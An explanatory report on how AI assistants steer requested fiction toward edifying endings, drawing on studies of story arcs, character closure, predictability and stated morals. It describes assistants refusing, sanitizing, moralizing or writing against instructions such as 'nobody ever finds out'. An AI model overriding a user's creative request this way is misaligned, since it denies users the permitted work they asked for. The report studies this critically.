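# When AI Assistants Give Stories Edifying Endings Nobody Asked For

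## What counts as steering a story toward an edifying ending

When a user asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for fiction, the story often has an *edifying ending*, meaning one that improves or reassures the reader. In these endings, someone learns a lesson, repents of a wrong, makes up a quarrel or accepts a loss. Sometimes the user wanted such an ending. This report is about *unrequested steering*, in which the assistant moves a story toward an outcome or message that the user neither asked for nor implied.

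Requests for fiction are common. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found them in 34% of 573,453 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, or 7.1% if each user counts once. The conversations came from volunteers, who do not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

### One request, five results

Suppose a user asks for an 800-word story about a bookkeeper who steals from her brother's bakery and lets an apprentice take the blame. The user adds that nobody ever finds out.

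An assistant that follows the request might have her skim small sums from the flour account for two years. The brother notices, remembers that the apprentice has a key to the office, and sends him away. In the last paragraph, she is at Sunday lunch, passing the bread.

Another version of the story is identical except for the final 150 words. In this one, the bookkeeper cannot sleep, drives to her brother's house at dawn and tells him everything, and the two of them go looking for the apprentice. The user said that nobody finds out, so her confession is an *override*, meaning that the assistant has written against an instruction. If the request had ended after "a bookkeeper who steals from her brother's bakery", the same confession would have been a *default*, which is whatever the model writes where the request leaves something open.

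In another version she escapes, as the user wished, but the narrator closes by remarking that money taken from people who trust us always costs more than it buys. Every event is as the user wanted, but the assistant has added a lesson. This is *moralizing*, which Li, Qu and Chang (2026) define in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, a small study of assistants as co-writers, as adding "moral lessons or ethical commentary" that the user did not request. A note below the story about the harm that theft does to family businesses would also count.

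In another version, the assistant removes the crime. The missing money turns out to be the repayment of an old loan that the brother had forgotten, and the apprentice gets his job back with an apology. This is *sanitizing*, which means removing or softening cruelty, guilt, conflict or loss that the story needs. It also overrides the request, since the user asked for a thief. Milder forms are harder to spot. The assistant may keep the theft but make the brother so cruel that he seems to deserve it, or it may have the apprentice find a better job right away.

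Finally, the assistant may decline to write the story, explain that it would rather not show a theft going unpunished, and offer one about honesty at work instead.

The labels can overlap, since a confession scene often includes a stated lesson. Some endings also follow the user's instructions without giving them the kind of story they wanted. If the bookkeeper stays undetected but spends the last page posting anonymous banknotes to the apprentice's mother, the user who wanted a story about getting away with it gets one about atonement. A checker who looks only for broken instructions would pass this ending.

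Readers who share a definition also apply it differently. In the co-writing study, three annotators labelled 24 sessions with one Gemini model, and their agreement on moralizing was 0.446, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more, at 0.630, on tone policing, the study's term for attempts to soften intense or negative expression, which is similar to sanitizing. Twenty-four sessions is a very small sample, but the lower agreement on moralizing is a reason to use several readers when counting lessons.

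Narratology has terms for the difference between the confession and the narrator's remark. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses *fabula* for the events of a story in the order they happened and *discourse* for the telling of them. The confession changes the fabula, while the remark changes only the discourse. So a test that tracks what happens to the bookkeeper will miss the narrator's lesson, and a test that looks for stated lessons will miss a theft that the assistant has turned into a loan.

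### Refusals and weak endings

A user who gets a refusal knows the story is missing and can rephrase the request, argue, or go to another model. Steering is harder to notice because the story still has the bakery and the apprentice the user asked for. Someone who generates fifty stories at a time may never read the last paragraph closely enough to see it.

Refusals also seem to be rare for ordinary fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models 10,272 premises inferred from short stories in published anthologies. The models refused 24 times in more than 51,000 attempts. Such premises are probably tamer than much of what users type, so the rate for grim requests could well be higher. Even so, a developer who measures only refusals would learn almost nothing about how these stories end.

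Weak writing is another problem distinct from steering. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of story rewriting, changes one event in a very short story about a girl named Kimmy who flies to Paris, so that the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The model has to write a new ending to match. One trained version of the open model Olmo returned the old ending, in which the party goes shopping and sees the sights and Kimmy is very excited. The model more likely copied the original text and missed the change than sanitized the story, although a quick count might class the cheerful ending as sanitizing. Steering would appear as a tendency in one direction across many stories, including coherent ones.

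Steering can also show up in good stories. *Art or Artifice?* (2023), a study of how to judge creative writing by machines, asked expert readers, among other things, whether a story's ending feels "natural and earned" or arbitrary and abrupt. A skilfully prepared confession could easily pass that test and still be an ending the user had ruled out. The bookkeeper's insomnia might begin on the first page, her brother's kindness might wear at her scene by scene, and her drive at dawn might feel inevitable.

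Polishing a story's sentences also does little to change its narrative choices. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults. They then ran a classifier that distinguishes machine stories from human ones by narrative choices alone, such as plot shape and how openly a theme is stated. Its score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. This suggests that asking for better prose is the wrong way to fix an ending, though the classifier uses more than 250 features, so the result does not prove that stated lessons in particular survived the rewrite.

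### Happy endings and edifying ones

A happy ending isn't necessarily an edifying one. The ending the user asked for is happy, at least for the bookkeeper, but nothing about it is edifying. She keeps the money, her brother still loves her, and lunch is pleasant. Treating the whole matter as a surplus of happy endings would therefore get her case backwards.

A sad version of the story can still be edifying. Suppose the bakery fails and the brother dies without learning the truth, but years later the bookkeeper stands at his grave, finally understands what she took from him, and finds she can live with it. The reader still comes away with a lesson and some peace. A program that scores the mood of each passage would show a steady decline and no sign of softening. Russell and colleagues describe this pattern in their machine-written stories. A grieving character's arc typically ends with the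 narrator stating what the character has learned, and acceptance or inner understanding resolves the plot more often than in human work.

Closure is also different from comfort. *Returning to the Start* (2024) quotes the philosopher Noël Carroll's definition of closure as the feeling of finality that comes when a narrative has answered the questions it raised most prominently. The main question in the bakery story is whether she will be caught, and "no" answers it completely. A user can therefore want a firmly closed story without comfort, but an assistant that treats them as the same thing will keep supplying both.

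### Why a default is not yet a fault

Every request for a story leaves out most of the details. The user who wrote two sentences about the bookkeeper did not mention the town, the season, the brother's age or what the apprentice looked like, so the model has to make these up. It also has to make up the ending if the user has not given one. A confession is an ordinary way to end a story about theft, so one such ending is not evidence of steering when the user left the ending open.

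A default is interesting because it repeats. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that more than half of the 20,000 stories researchers generated with four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI featured a lighthouse. A user who asks for one story and gets a lighthouse has no reason to complain, since the narrow range is visible only across many stories. The same is true of endings, though an ending usually carries more of a story's meaning than its scenery does. To find a model's default ending, a tester has to send the same open request many times and count how often each kind of ending appears.

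An ending that the user requested or implied doesn't count as steering. A parent who wants a bedtime story for a four-year-old has implied a gentle ending, and someone who asks for a fable has asked for a moral. Gupta and colleagues list happy endings among the things that users often request outright. Raw scores for moralizing therefore need careful interpretation. The StoryScope score, which runs from 1 to 5, measures how explicitly a story states its themes or morals, whether or not anybody wanted them stated, so a good fable would rightly score high without any steering.

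### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers make an assistant in stages, and its habits in fiction could come from any of them.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer trains a large network on trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions look like that. Given the bakery request, a base model might write the story, or it might just as easily produce three more writing prompts.

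Everything after this point is *post-training*. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer trains the model on many pairs of requests and good responses, again by next-token prediction, so that it produces similar responses. The model learns the form of an answer, and if the pairs include stories, it can also imitate their endings.

Next comes *preference optimization*. Raters, who may be people or other models, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the marked pairs are the *preference data*. In the older method the developer uses them to train a *reward model*, which reads an answer and gives it a score. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the developer maximizes is roughly

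average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. A large β holds the model near where it began. A small one lets it chase the score, and Lambert describes what can follow: the score keeps climbing while the answers get worse, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what users want.

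The newer method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), does not use a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model has trained on, describes DPO as fine-tuning directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Both methods rely on comparisons of whole responses. If raters even slightly preferred stories in which the bookkeeper confesses, training could pass that preference on to the model, even though nobody had written a rule about confessions.

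The remaining stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model and checks, for example, whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Such a rule can check whether a story is 800 words long, but not whether the bookkeeper should have owned up.

Current practice is more complicated than this sequence. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of post-training, and that developers of the most complex models have not published the full details. In some recent recipes, developers train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

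The clearest view of the training process comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the data, code and intermediate versions for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days to finish base training and about 9 more for post-training. Anyone can download the intermediate versions, give the same half-finished story to the base model and each of its successors, and compare what they write. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32-billion-parameter Olmo models.

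## Testing how stories end

A tester can find out how models tend to end stories by giving several of them the same half-finished story. The tester can also send an open request, such as "write a story about a bookkeeper who steals from her brother's bakery", or take a published story and send a premise that could have led to it. The choice of method limits what the results can show, as do the human stories used for comparison, the readers who judge the endings and the number of stories.

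### What to send the model

An open request is closest to what users type, and it brings out the model's default, but it gives the tester no human baseline. If 70 of 100 bakery stories end in a confession, the model has a habit, but human writers might have the bookkeeper confess just as often. To find out, someone has to pay writers to answer the same request, which is slow but possible. *Tell Me a Story*, a corpus that Li and colleagues used in their Olmo study, contains 230 stories that 28 recruited writers wrote from set prompts.

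Researchers can easily pair each machine story with a human one by inferring the premise of the human story and giving it to a model. Russell and colleagues did this on a large scale. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model write a prompt for each of 200 stories from Reddit. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a film's genre and reworded versions of its title and opening sentences.

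The comparison is somewhat uneven because the human author never worked from the premise, and whoever infers it has to decide how much of the ending to reveal. A premise that mentions the bookkeeper's guilt hints at a confession, while one in which nobody ever finds out rules it out.

A shared premise also makes stories resemble each other, which a tester can mistake for a shared habit. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, compared 51,240 of the StoryScope stories on 213 narrative features. Stories that two different models wrote from the same premise were about 41% closer than stories from similar but different premises. So if five models all end one premise with a reconciliation, the premise may be the reason. When Sedaghat Payam excluded the features that each premise seemed most likely to determine, the figure fell only from 0.409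 to 0.406. But this check is weak, because it removed only about two of the 213 features per premise. It is safer to use many unrelated premises and look for endings that recur across them.

A continuation test holds the opening fixed and compares the model's ending with the author's own. It also suits a base model, which may not follow a request to write a story. The position of the cut matters a good deal. Li and colleagues cut their stories at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the length. At 40%, the continuation still determines whether anyone catches the bookkeeper. At 90%, the plot has probably settled that, and the test mostly measures whether the last page turns reflective. The model may reproduce the original ending if the story was in its training data. The human opening may also set a tone the model would not have produced on its own, in which case the test may understate the model's default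 tendency toward edifying endings.

### Which human stories to compare with

Whether machine stories seem different from human ones can depend on which human stories are used for comparison. In Li and colleagues' data, 41% of sentences in *New Yorker* stories carried surprise, curiosity or conflict, compared with 26.5% in *Tell Me a Story* and 23.2% on StoryStar, a website where anyone can post. A machine story at 25% would be well below the *New Yorker* figure but close to StoryStar's.

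The right baseline depends on the complaint. A novelist who finds an assistant's endings tame is probably comparing them with published fiction. Someone who wants to know whether the model departs from what most people would write needs amateur stories, preferably written to the same prompts. Using both baselines adds little work and shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of baseline.

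### Who judges the endings

Human readers are expensive because they need training. Tian and colleagues recruited 16 people with a background in English or story analysis, trained them over several sessions and assigned three to each plot. Their agreement on the overall shape of a plot, corrected for chance, was 0.62. That is respectable for literary judgment, but readers still labeled some plots differently.

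What the tester asks readers also matters. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of ratings favoured the machine story over its human counterpart for enjoyment. But Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bissell and colleagues in which readers found human endings more surprising and liked them better. The two results concern different stories and questions, and neither shows whether a model softened anything. The answer to a factual question, such as whether the bookkeeper tells anyone what she did, depends much less on taste.

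Model judges cost little to run, but their accuracy varies widely, so a tester has to check it. Brei and colleagues had people label 100 stories by hand, then tried two models on them with the same instructions. Llama-70B scored 75 and GPT-4o-mini scored 39 at judging whether a story settles its main character's affairs. These are F1 scores, which reach 100 when a judge finds every case and flags no false ones. Random guessing would have scored about 50.

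### GPT-4's film plots

Tian and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. They collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out well-known films that GPT-4 might remember, and had the model write a counterpart to each. Their annotators reviewed 440 of the 1,638 plots, which averaged about 700 words.

The annotators assigned each plot one of seven story arcs, in a scheme that goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. The main character's fortunes rise steadily in Rags to Riches and sink in Riches to Rags. They fall and then recover in Man in a Hole, and do so twice in Double Man in a Hole. In Icarus they rise and then drop sharply. In Cinderella they rise, fall and rise again, while in Oedipus they fall, rise and fall again.

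| Story arc | Human plots | GPT-4 plots |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches | 4.4% | 13.0% |

Man in a Hole was the most common arc in the human plots, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time.

The annotators also marked five turning points in each plot, from the event that sets the story going to the climax. The first three came at about the same place in human and machine plots. The major setback and the climax came earlier in GPT-4's plots, which left more of the story for the aftermath.

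For mood, GPT-4 gave three adjectives for the main character's feelings at each sentence, and these were scored using a dictionary of word ratings. The human plots were darker and more intense, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end. This is the least certain of the three results, because GPT-4 was describing the feelings of characters it had invented and may have read them as happier than a person would.

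One pair of plots illustrates the difference. In the horror film *The Dark and the Wicked*, a brother and sister return to the family farm, where their father is dying. Their mother hangs herself, and a demon tricks the brother into cutting his own throat, then takes the sister. In GPT-4's version, the siblings learn that their ancestors stole the land from Native Americans. They make amends, the haunting fades, their father's breathing steadies and the neighbours help restore the ranch. The climax comes at sentence 28 of 32 in the human synopsis and at sentence 22 of 31 in GPT-4's. Most of the rest of GPT-4's version describes the calm afterwards, and by the end it calls the twilight a testament to the siblings' "bravery and acquired wisdom".

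GPT-4 had the film's genre, horror, but not its ending, so the ending it wrote was a default. That ending was also clearly edifying, but the label "Man in a Hole" shows only that the family's fortunes recovered. The label would have been the same if the siblings had burned the demon out with petrol.

The arcs can also mislead in the other direction. In a later experiment, GPT-4 wrote stories to requested arcs, and one annotator objected to a story in which nearly everyone suffers a disaster and the main character goes to jail. Counting arcs would probably make that story look like evidence against softening, even though it ends by explaining that "the deepest falls lead to the most poignant tales".

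The study covered only GPT-4 and film synopses, which have no room for the quiet last scene of a short story. Its exact shares may not hold for current models. Later work points the same way on tone, though not on story arcs. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science fiction and found them markedly more positive in machine-written stories.

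### How many stories a test needs

Riches to Rags and Oedipus, both of which end badly, together made up 23.9% of the human plots and 3.0% of GPT-4's. A gap that wide is easy to detect. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of stories on each side and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

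For the falling arcs, the term in square brackets is 0.239 × 0.761 + 0.030 × 0.970, or about 0.211. Multiplying it by 7.84 and dividing by 0.209² gives about 38 stories per group.

Now suppose a developer wants to know whether retraining a model has raised its share of bleak endings from 20% to 25%. The bracketed term is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.3475. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,090 stories from each version of the model. That is almost thirty times as many as in the earlier example, for a gap roughly a quarter as wide. With 50 stories from each version, the developer would detect the change only about 9% of the time and would most likely report no change.

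Both figures assume that the judge labels every ending correctly. If it mislabels one ending in ten in each direction, true rates of 25% and 20% will appear as 30% and 26%, and the test will need about 1,970 stories a side. Improving the judge may well be cheaper than generating another 900 stories.

The formula also treats the stories as independent, which they aren't if many come from the same prompt. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of stories per prompt and ρ is the correlation between endings written to the same prompt. With ten stories per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, n rises from 1,090 to about 3,050. New prompts therefore add more information than extra stories from old ones, unless the tester wants to know what the model does with one particular request.

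Checking many traits at once makes false alarms more likely. Someone who checks eight independent traits at the 5% level has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Naming the trait of interest before looking at the results helps avoid this problem.

### Whether the story settles its main character

Brei and colleagues did examine eight traits. CASPER, their classifier, uses pairs of opposites from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman:

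- stylized or natural
- coherent or incoherent
- whole or fragmentary
- literal or symbolic
- complex or simple
- transparent or opaque
- dynamic or static
- closed or open

A closed character has a clear resolution, "with all questions about them settled by the story's end".

The 200 human stories came from a Reddit forum for short fiction, fifty each from domestic fiction, romance, science fiction and fantasy, and suspense. Seven open models wrote three stories for each inferred prompt and GPT-4o-mini wrote one, 4,400 in total. Llama-70B then labelled the main character of every story.

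On seven of the eight pairs, most human stories and most machine stories fell on the same side. The exception was closure, where most machine stories settled their main character's affairs while most human writers left them open. The percentages also showed smaller differences, with machine characters more often stylized and more often changing during the story. Brei and colleagues conjecture that such characters help to convey a moral, but they did not measure morals.

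The reliability of the closure result depends partly on the judge, Llama-70B, which graded some of its own stories. On the hand-labelled stories, people classified 41% of the main characters as closed, while Llama-70B classified only 25% that way. If it missed closed characters equally often in human and machine stories, the gap would still run in the same direction. The paper reports error rates only for both kinds of story combined, so readers can't check this.

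A bigger limitation is that the models are small or old. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, the open models range from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and most have a knowledge cutoff in 2023. Size made little difference within that range, but the models people use in late 2026 are much larger.

The tendency also varied. In science fiction and fantasy, 59% of machine characters were given closure and the rest were left open. Only 3% of the prompts produced the same closure label on every run, so a tester who generates one story per prompt will learn little about what the models do with that prompt.

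A story can be closed without being moral, as the undetected bookkeeper shows. A story can also carry a lesson that none of the eight pairs captures. Brei and colleagues illustrate a literal character, one who stands for nothing beyond the story, with a tale about an archivist named Lydia who has to deal with a time-travelling Socrates. After she challenges him, Socrates concludes aloud that gripping the past too tightly can block wisdom in the present, and the evening turns into a generous exchange of views. Lydia still counts as literal, even though Socrates states the story's lesson outright.

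### How early a reader could guess the ending

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measure how predictable a story's ending is, which they treat as the reverse of narrative tension. Their method, *100-Endings*, starts a tenth of the way into a story and moves forward sentence by sentence. At each stop, the open model Qwen3-32B reads the text so far and writes 100 short predictions of how the story ends. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with what really follows and answers yes or no. The share of noes is the *no-rate*:

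no-rate = predictions that do not match ÷ 100

If 85 of the 100 predictions miss, the no-rate at that point is 0.85. The story's score is the average no-rate over all the stops. The late score is the average over the last fifth of the text, and it is more useful for judging endings.

The machine stories came from ten models at the top of EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public leaderboard. The last column of the table shows the leaderboard's scores, out of 100. The score for each human collection is based on between 31 and 53 stories.

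| Source | Stories | No-rate, whole story | No-rate, last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| *Tell Me a Story* | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

In the last fifth of the story, about 61% of the predictions were still wrong for *New Yorker* stories, compared with about 22% for machine-written ones. Sui and colleagues conclude that the models resolve their stories too early.

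The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. The models' late score is 0.39 below the magazine's but only 0.10 below *Tell Me a Story*'s. Most of the difference is between professional writers and everyone else, including the models.

Length also accounts for part of the gap. The magazine's stories were about two and a half times as long as the models', and longer *New Yorker* stories had much higher late scores than shorter ones. Among stories of roughly 1,100 to 1,800 words, the late scores were 0.325 for the magazine and 0.222 for the models. Between 1,800 and 3,100 words, they were 0.551 and 0.295. The magazine scored higher in every length band, so the gap is real, but it may be much smaller than the overall figures at the lengths users often request.

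The checks against human readers were small. Five experts rated the tension in six stories, and their ranking broadly followed the no-rate, with a correlation of 0.657, though with so few stories that could be chance. Three of the experts also judged 600 individual predictions. Where two of them agreed, the model judge matched their verdict 68.3% of the time, close to the 70.5% rate at which any two experts agreed. The model judge did worst in the later parts of stories, where the experts agreed most. All six stories were machine-written, so these checks don't directly test how well the method works on *New Yorker* fiction.

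The model judge is instructed to accept a prediction if the characters, the types of events or the "emotional arc" match. The human experts had a stricter rule, which required the specific event to occur. This difference matters particularly for edifying endings. Suppose a story ends with two sisters making peace at a hospital bed, and the prediction is that they make peace at a wedding. The experts should reject it, but the model judge may well accept it. Stories with familiar emotional endings could therefore score as more predictable than their events are.

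Qwen may also predict the endings of other models' stories more easily than a human reader would, because it would have ended them in a similar way. But some of the *New Yorker* stories, which date from 1945 to 2019, may have been in Qwen's training data. That would make their endings easier to predict and narrow the gap.

A low score doesn't mean that a story is bad or that it ends in a lesson. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", published in the *New Yorker*, scores 0.403, well below the models' average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a romance in which a film star hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. The no-rate fell sharply about two-thirds of the way through, when the owner offered him tea in the back room. The rest is easy to foresee, but nobody repents, and the last line is only that neither of them suggested he leave any sooner. Sui and colleagues raised their models' scores with detailed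 story plans, but a story made tenser in this way could still end in a lesson.

### Why a model judge preferred the machine stories

EQ-Bench ranks the same collections very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each story there using a rubric of 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity. It gave the ten leading models an average of 81.9 and the *New Yorker* 78.6. The lead is small, and the magazine's score has a margin of 2.8 points either way. Still, a judge that rates unrevised machine drafts as highly as professional fiction, or higher, is hard to rely on to detect subtle faults.

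Sui and colleagues argue that the rubric is missing something, because a model writing a story in one pass is unlikely to outdo authors who revise for months and then face competitive selection. The criteria reward fluent prose, complete structure and adherence to instructions, all of which models do well. The judge also reads the whole story before grading, so it keeps no record of what a reader would have known halfway through. Another cause may be that models tend to favour text like their own.

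Better criteria may not be enough. Eight of the 22 criteria already concern tension, and they include penalties for "incongruent ending positivity" and "unearned transformations", which nearly describe an unwanted edifying ending. GPT-5.2 averaged 83.9 on those eight, while *New Yorker* stories averaged 78.4. A developer who added a line about forced happy endings to a rubric, then left the scoring to a model, might see excellent scores even if the stories hadn't changed.

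Reward models show a similar pattern. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested them on pairs of stories with one marked as better. They were much less accurate when a human had written the better story and a machine the worse one than when machines had written both. This could partly reflect ordinary taste, since many readers in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* enjoyed the machine stories more. But a judge that generally favors machine fiction, whatever the reason, will also tend not to penalize its endings.

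### The bakery story under three measures

Suppose a tester applied all three measures to some of the possible endings of the bakery story. The results would probably look like this:

| Ending | Story arc | Main character | Late no-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes the bread at lunch, and nobody ever knows | Steady or rising | Closed | Low if nothing threatens her |
| The same, with a remark from the narrator about what stolen money costs | Steady or rising | Closed | Low if nothing threatens her |
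| She confesses at dawn, and her brother forgives her | Man in a Hole | Closed | Low if her guilt builds from page one, high if it comes from nowhere |
| The bakery fails, her brother dies, and she finds peace at his grave | Riches to Rags | Closed | Low once he falls ill |

The first two rows are identical, although only the second story moralizes. All four stories have the same result for closure. The graveside ending would count as one of the bleak plots that GPT-4 supposedly avoided, and an unexpected confession would score high for tension. A judge can tell these stories apart only by looking at what the bookkeeper does about the theft and what the narrator says about it.

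## Testing for stated lessons and moral tidiness

Russell and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what characters do about their wrongs and what narrators say about them. Their method, StoryScope, consists of several hundred specific questions about a story, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme and whether the plot resolves through action or acceptance. They applied it to 61,608 human and machine stories averaging about 4,750 words.

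### How StoryScope scores a story

The 10,272 human stories came from anthologies in Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* names Joyce Carol Oates, Stephen King, Louis L'Amour and Harlan Ellison among the authors. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each story into a writing prompt of up to 120 words. Five models from 2025 and 2026 then wrote a story for each prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The only exceptions were 13 refusals from Claude and 11 from Gemini.

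Models also wrote the questions. For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 summarized the human story and the five machine stories in a fixed template, then listed how the six summaries differed. From those differences it proposed 408 questions with fixed answers, and merging near-duplicates left 304. Gemini 3 Flash then answered all 304 for every story, without being told who wrote it.

Thirty features reliably separated human stories from machine ones, and on each feature all five models differed from the human stories in the same direction. Seven of these features relate to edifying endings. The machine column shows the average across the five models.

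| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| How openly the story states its themes or morals (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| How heavily it foregrounds moral or philosophical questions (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| The main events resolve through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
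| The protagonist's choice brings about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The story treats the protagonist's choices as morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

Russell and colleagues describe the machine stories as roughly 20% more explicit and moralizing, because 3.94 is 1.2 times 3.28. That percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would have given 29%. It is clearer to say that the machine stories scored about two-thirds of a point higher.

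In 52% of the published stories, the narrator comments on the theme, so one such comment is weak evidence that a model has steered a story. Of every 100 machine stories, 77 contain a comment, which is 25 more than if the models commented only as often as the human authors. That excess is about a third of the 77. For endings in acceptance, the excess is 20 out of 47, or a little over two-fifths. Most machine stories (53%) still resolve in some other way or not at all.

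The features detect different versions of the bakery story. If the bookkeeper escapes and the narrator remarks on the consequences of stealing, the story would score higher for stated themes. If she makes her peace at her brother's grave, it would count as resolved through acceptance, however bleak the rest is. A confession at dawn would probably count as the protagonist's choice but not as acceptance, because she resolves the plot by acting. The 47% therefore excludes many confessions and apologies that a user might also find edifying.

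### How far to trust the scores

With this many stories, sampling error is only about one percentage point on the larger gaps. The main uncertainty is whether Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions correctly, especially since it also wrote a sixth of the stories.

Gemini's answers were consistent across five runs, with an agreement of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Russell and colleagues also had two people answer 240 of the questions, across 12 stories. Gemini's agreement was 0.91 with one person and 0.77 with the other, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.74, so by that standard the model was as reliable as a human reader.

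However, the check covered 20 questions per story, so at most 12 of each person's answers could have been about moralizing. The paper also does not report agreement separately for human and machine stories. If Gemini detects a stated theme more easily in prose that resembles its own, part of the gap comes from the scorer. A tester interested only in moralizing could check for this by having people read a few hundred closing pages from both kinds of story.

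The prompts are a bigger problem. Russell and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to convey each story's "essence / theme / style", so the models often received the theme as part of the request. The sample prompt in their paper is for a story about Temperance Brennan, a bioarchaeologist who reluctantly helps the police with two sets of burned remains. The work is supposed to challenge her detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that ends this story with Brennan understanding something new is following the prompt, whereas the original story's author had no such instructions.

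Some of the measured difference therefore probably comes from the models following their prompts. How much is unknown, because nobody has run the same models on prompts that give only the characters and the situation. Such a test would be fairly cheap, since Russell and colleagues generated and scored their entire corpus for about $4,400.

Length is a less likely explanation. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote about 3,000 words on average, half as many as the human authors, and a shorter story has less room for ambiguity or subplots. But Claude and GPT wrote slightly more than the human authors and showed the same tendency.

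The choice of human stories could widen or narrow the gap. The collection includes work by Dickens, Wilde and Poe, and some narrators in older fiction comment freely. A modern baseline might have fewer such narrators, which would widen the gap, while amateur stories might have more and narrow it. StoryScope has no amateur group, so it cannot show whether the models moralize more than most people who write for pleasure.

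### Differences between the models

The published figures for moralizing and acceptance are averages, so they do not show which model moralizes most. Russell and colleagues do report the traits that distinguish each model, and several of these concern endings.

Gemini's stories had the tidiest endings and long passages of aftermath, even though the scorer labelled the settings of 88% of them bleak and oppressive. A user who asks Gemini for a dark story may therefore get a bleak setting but a tidy ending.

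Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source, and its stories favoured epilogues and quiet endings. An epilogue is a convenient place for a lesson, though it doesn't have to carry one. Claude honoured and extended literary tradition in 62% of its stories, compared with between 39% and 56% for the other sources.

GPT was the least tidy of the five models in some respects. It subverted the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, against 27% to 36% for the others, and it more often left reconciliations partial or ambiguous. But its narrators, like the others', tended to explain the theme, so a tester who checked only whether characters reconcile might wrongly conclude that GPT had no problem. DeepSeek and Kimi had few distinctive habits, and the classifier often confused them with Gemini.

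These profiles are less reliable than the differences between human and machine stories. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by 404 Media, listed dream sequences as GPT's peculiarity, while the current version lists gossip as a plot device. For anyone choosing a model for its endings, testing the current release is a better guide.

### From happy endings to accepting ones

The edifying ending seems to have changed since 2023, when GPT-4 rarely gave a film plot a tragic arc. In the 2026 results, endings are more sombre, and characters often come to terms with a loss that is never reversed.

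A 2024 story by GPT-4o falls between the two. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller had the model extract a premise from a prize-winning short story and write a new story from it. The premise was a parent's guilt and despair over a death caused by negligence and addiction. The published excerpt of the original ends with the father drunk in a playground, screaming a girl's name while other parents gather their children. In GPT-4o's version, a father named Sam was too drunk to take his five-year-old daughter outside, and a car killed her. He sits in the dark with her toy lion and a bottle, and doubts he will ever forgive himself. In the last three sentences, "a flicker of resolve began to stir", and he thinks he might honour her memory by trying to change.

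The story ends unhappily, with the child dead, the driver gone and Sam still drinking. But the premise asked for guilt and despair, and the model closed with the beginnings of reform. This is only one story, which the researchers chose to illustrate their argument, but it shows how little text an edifying turn needs.

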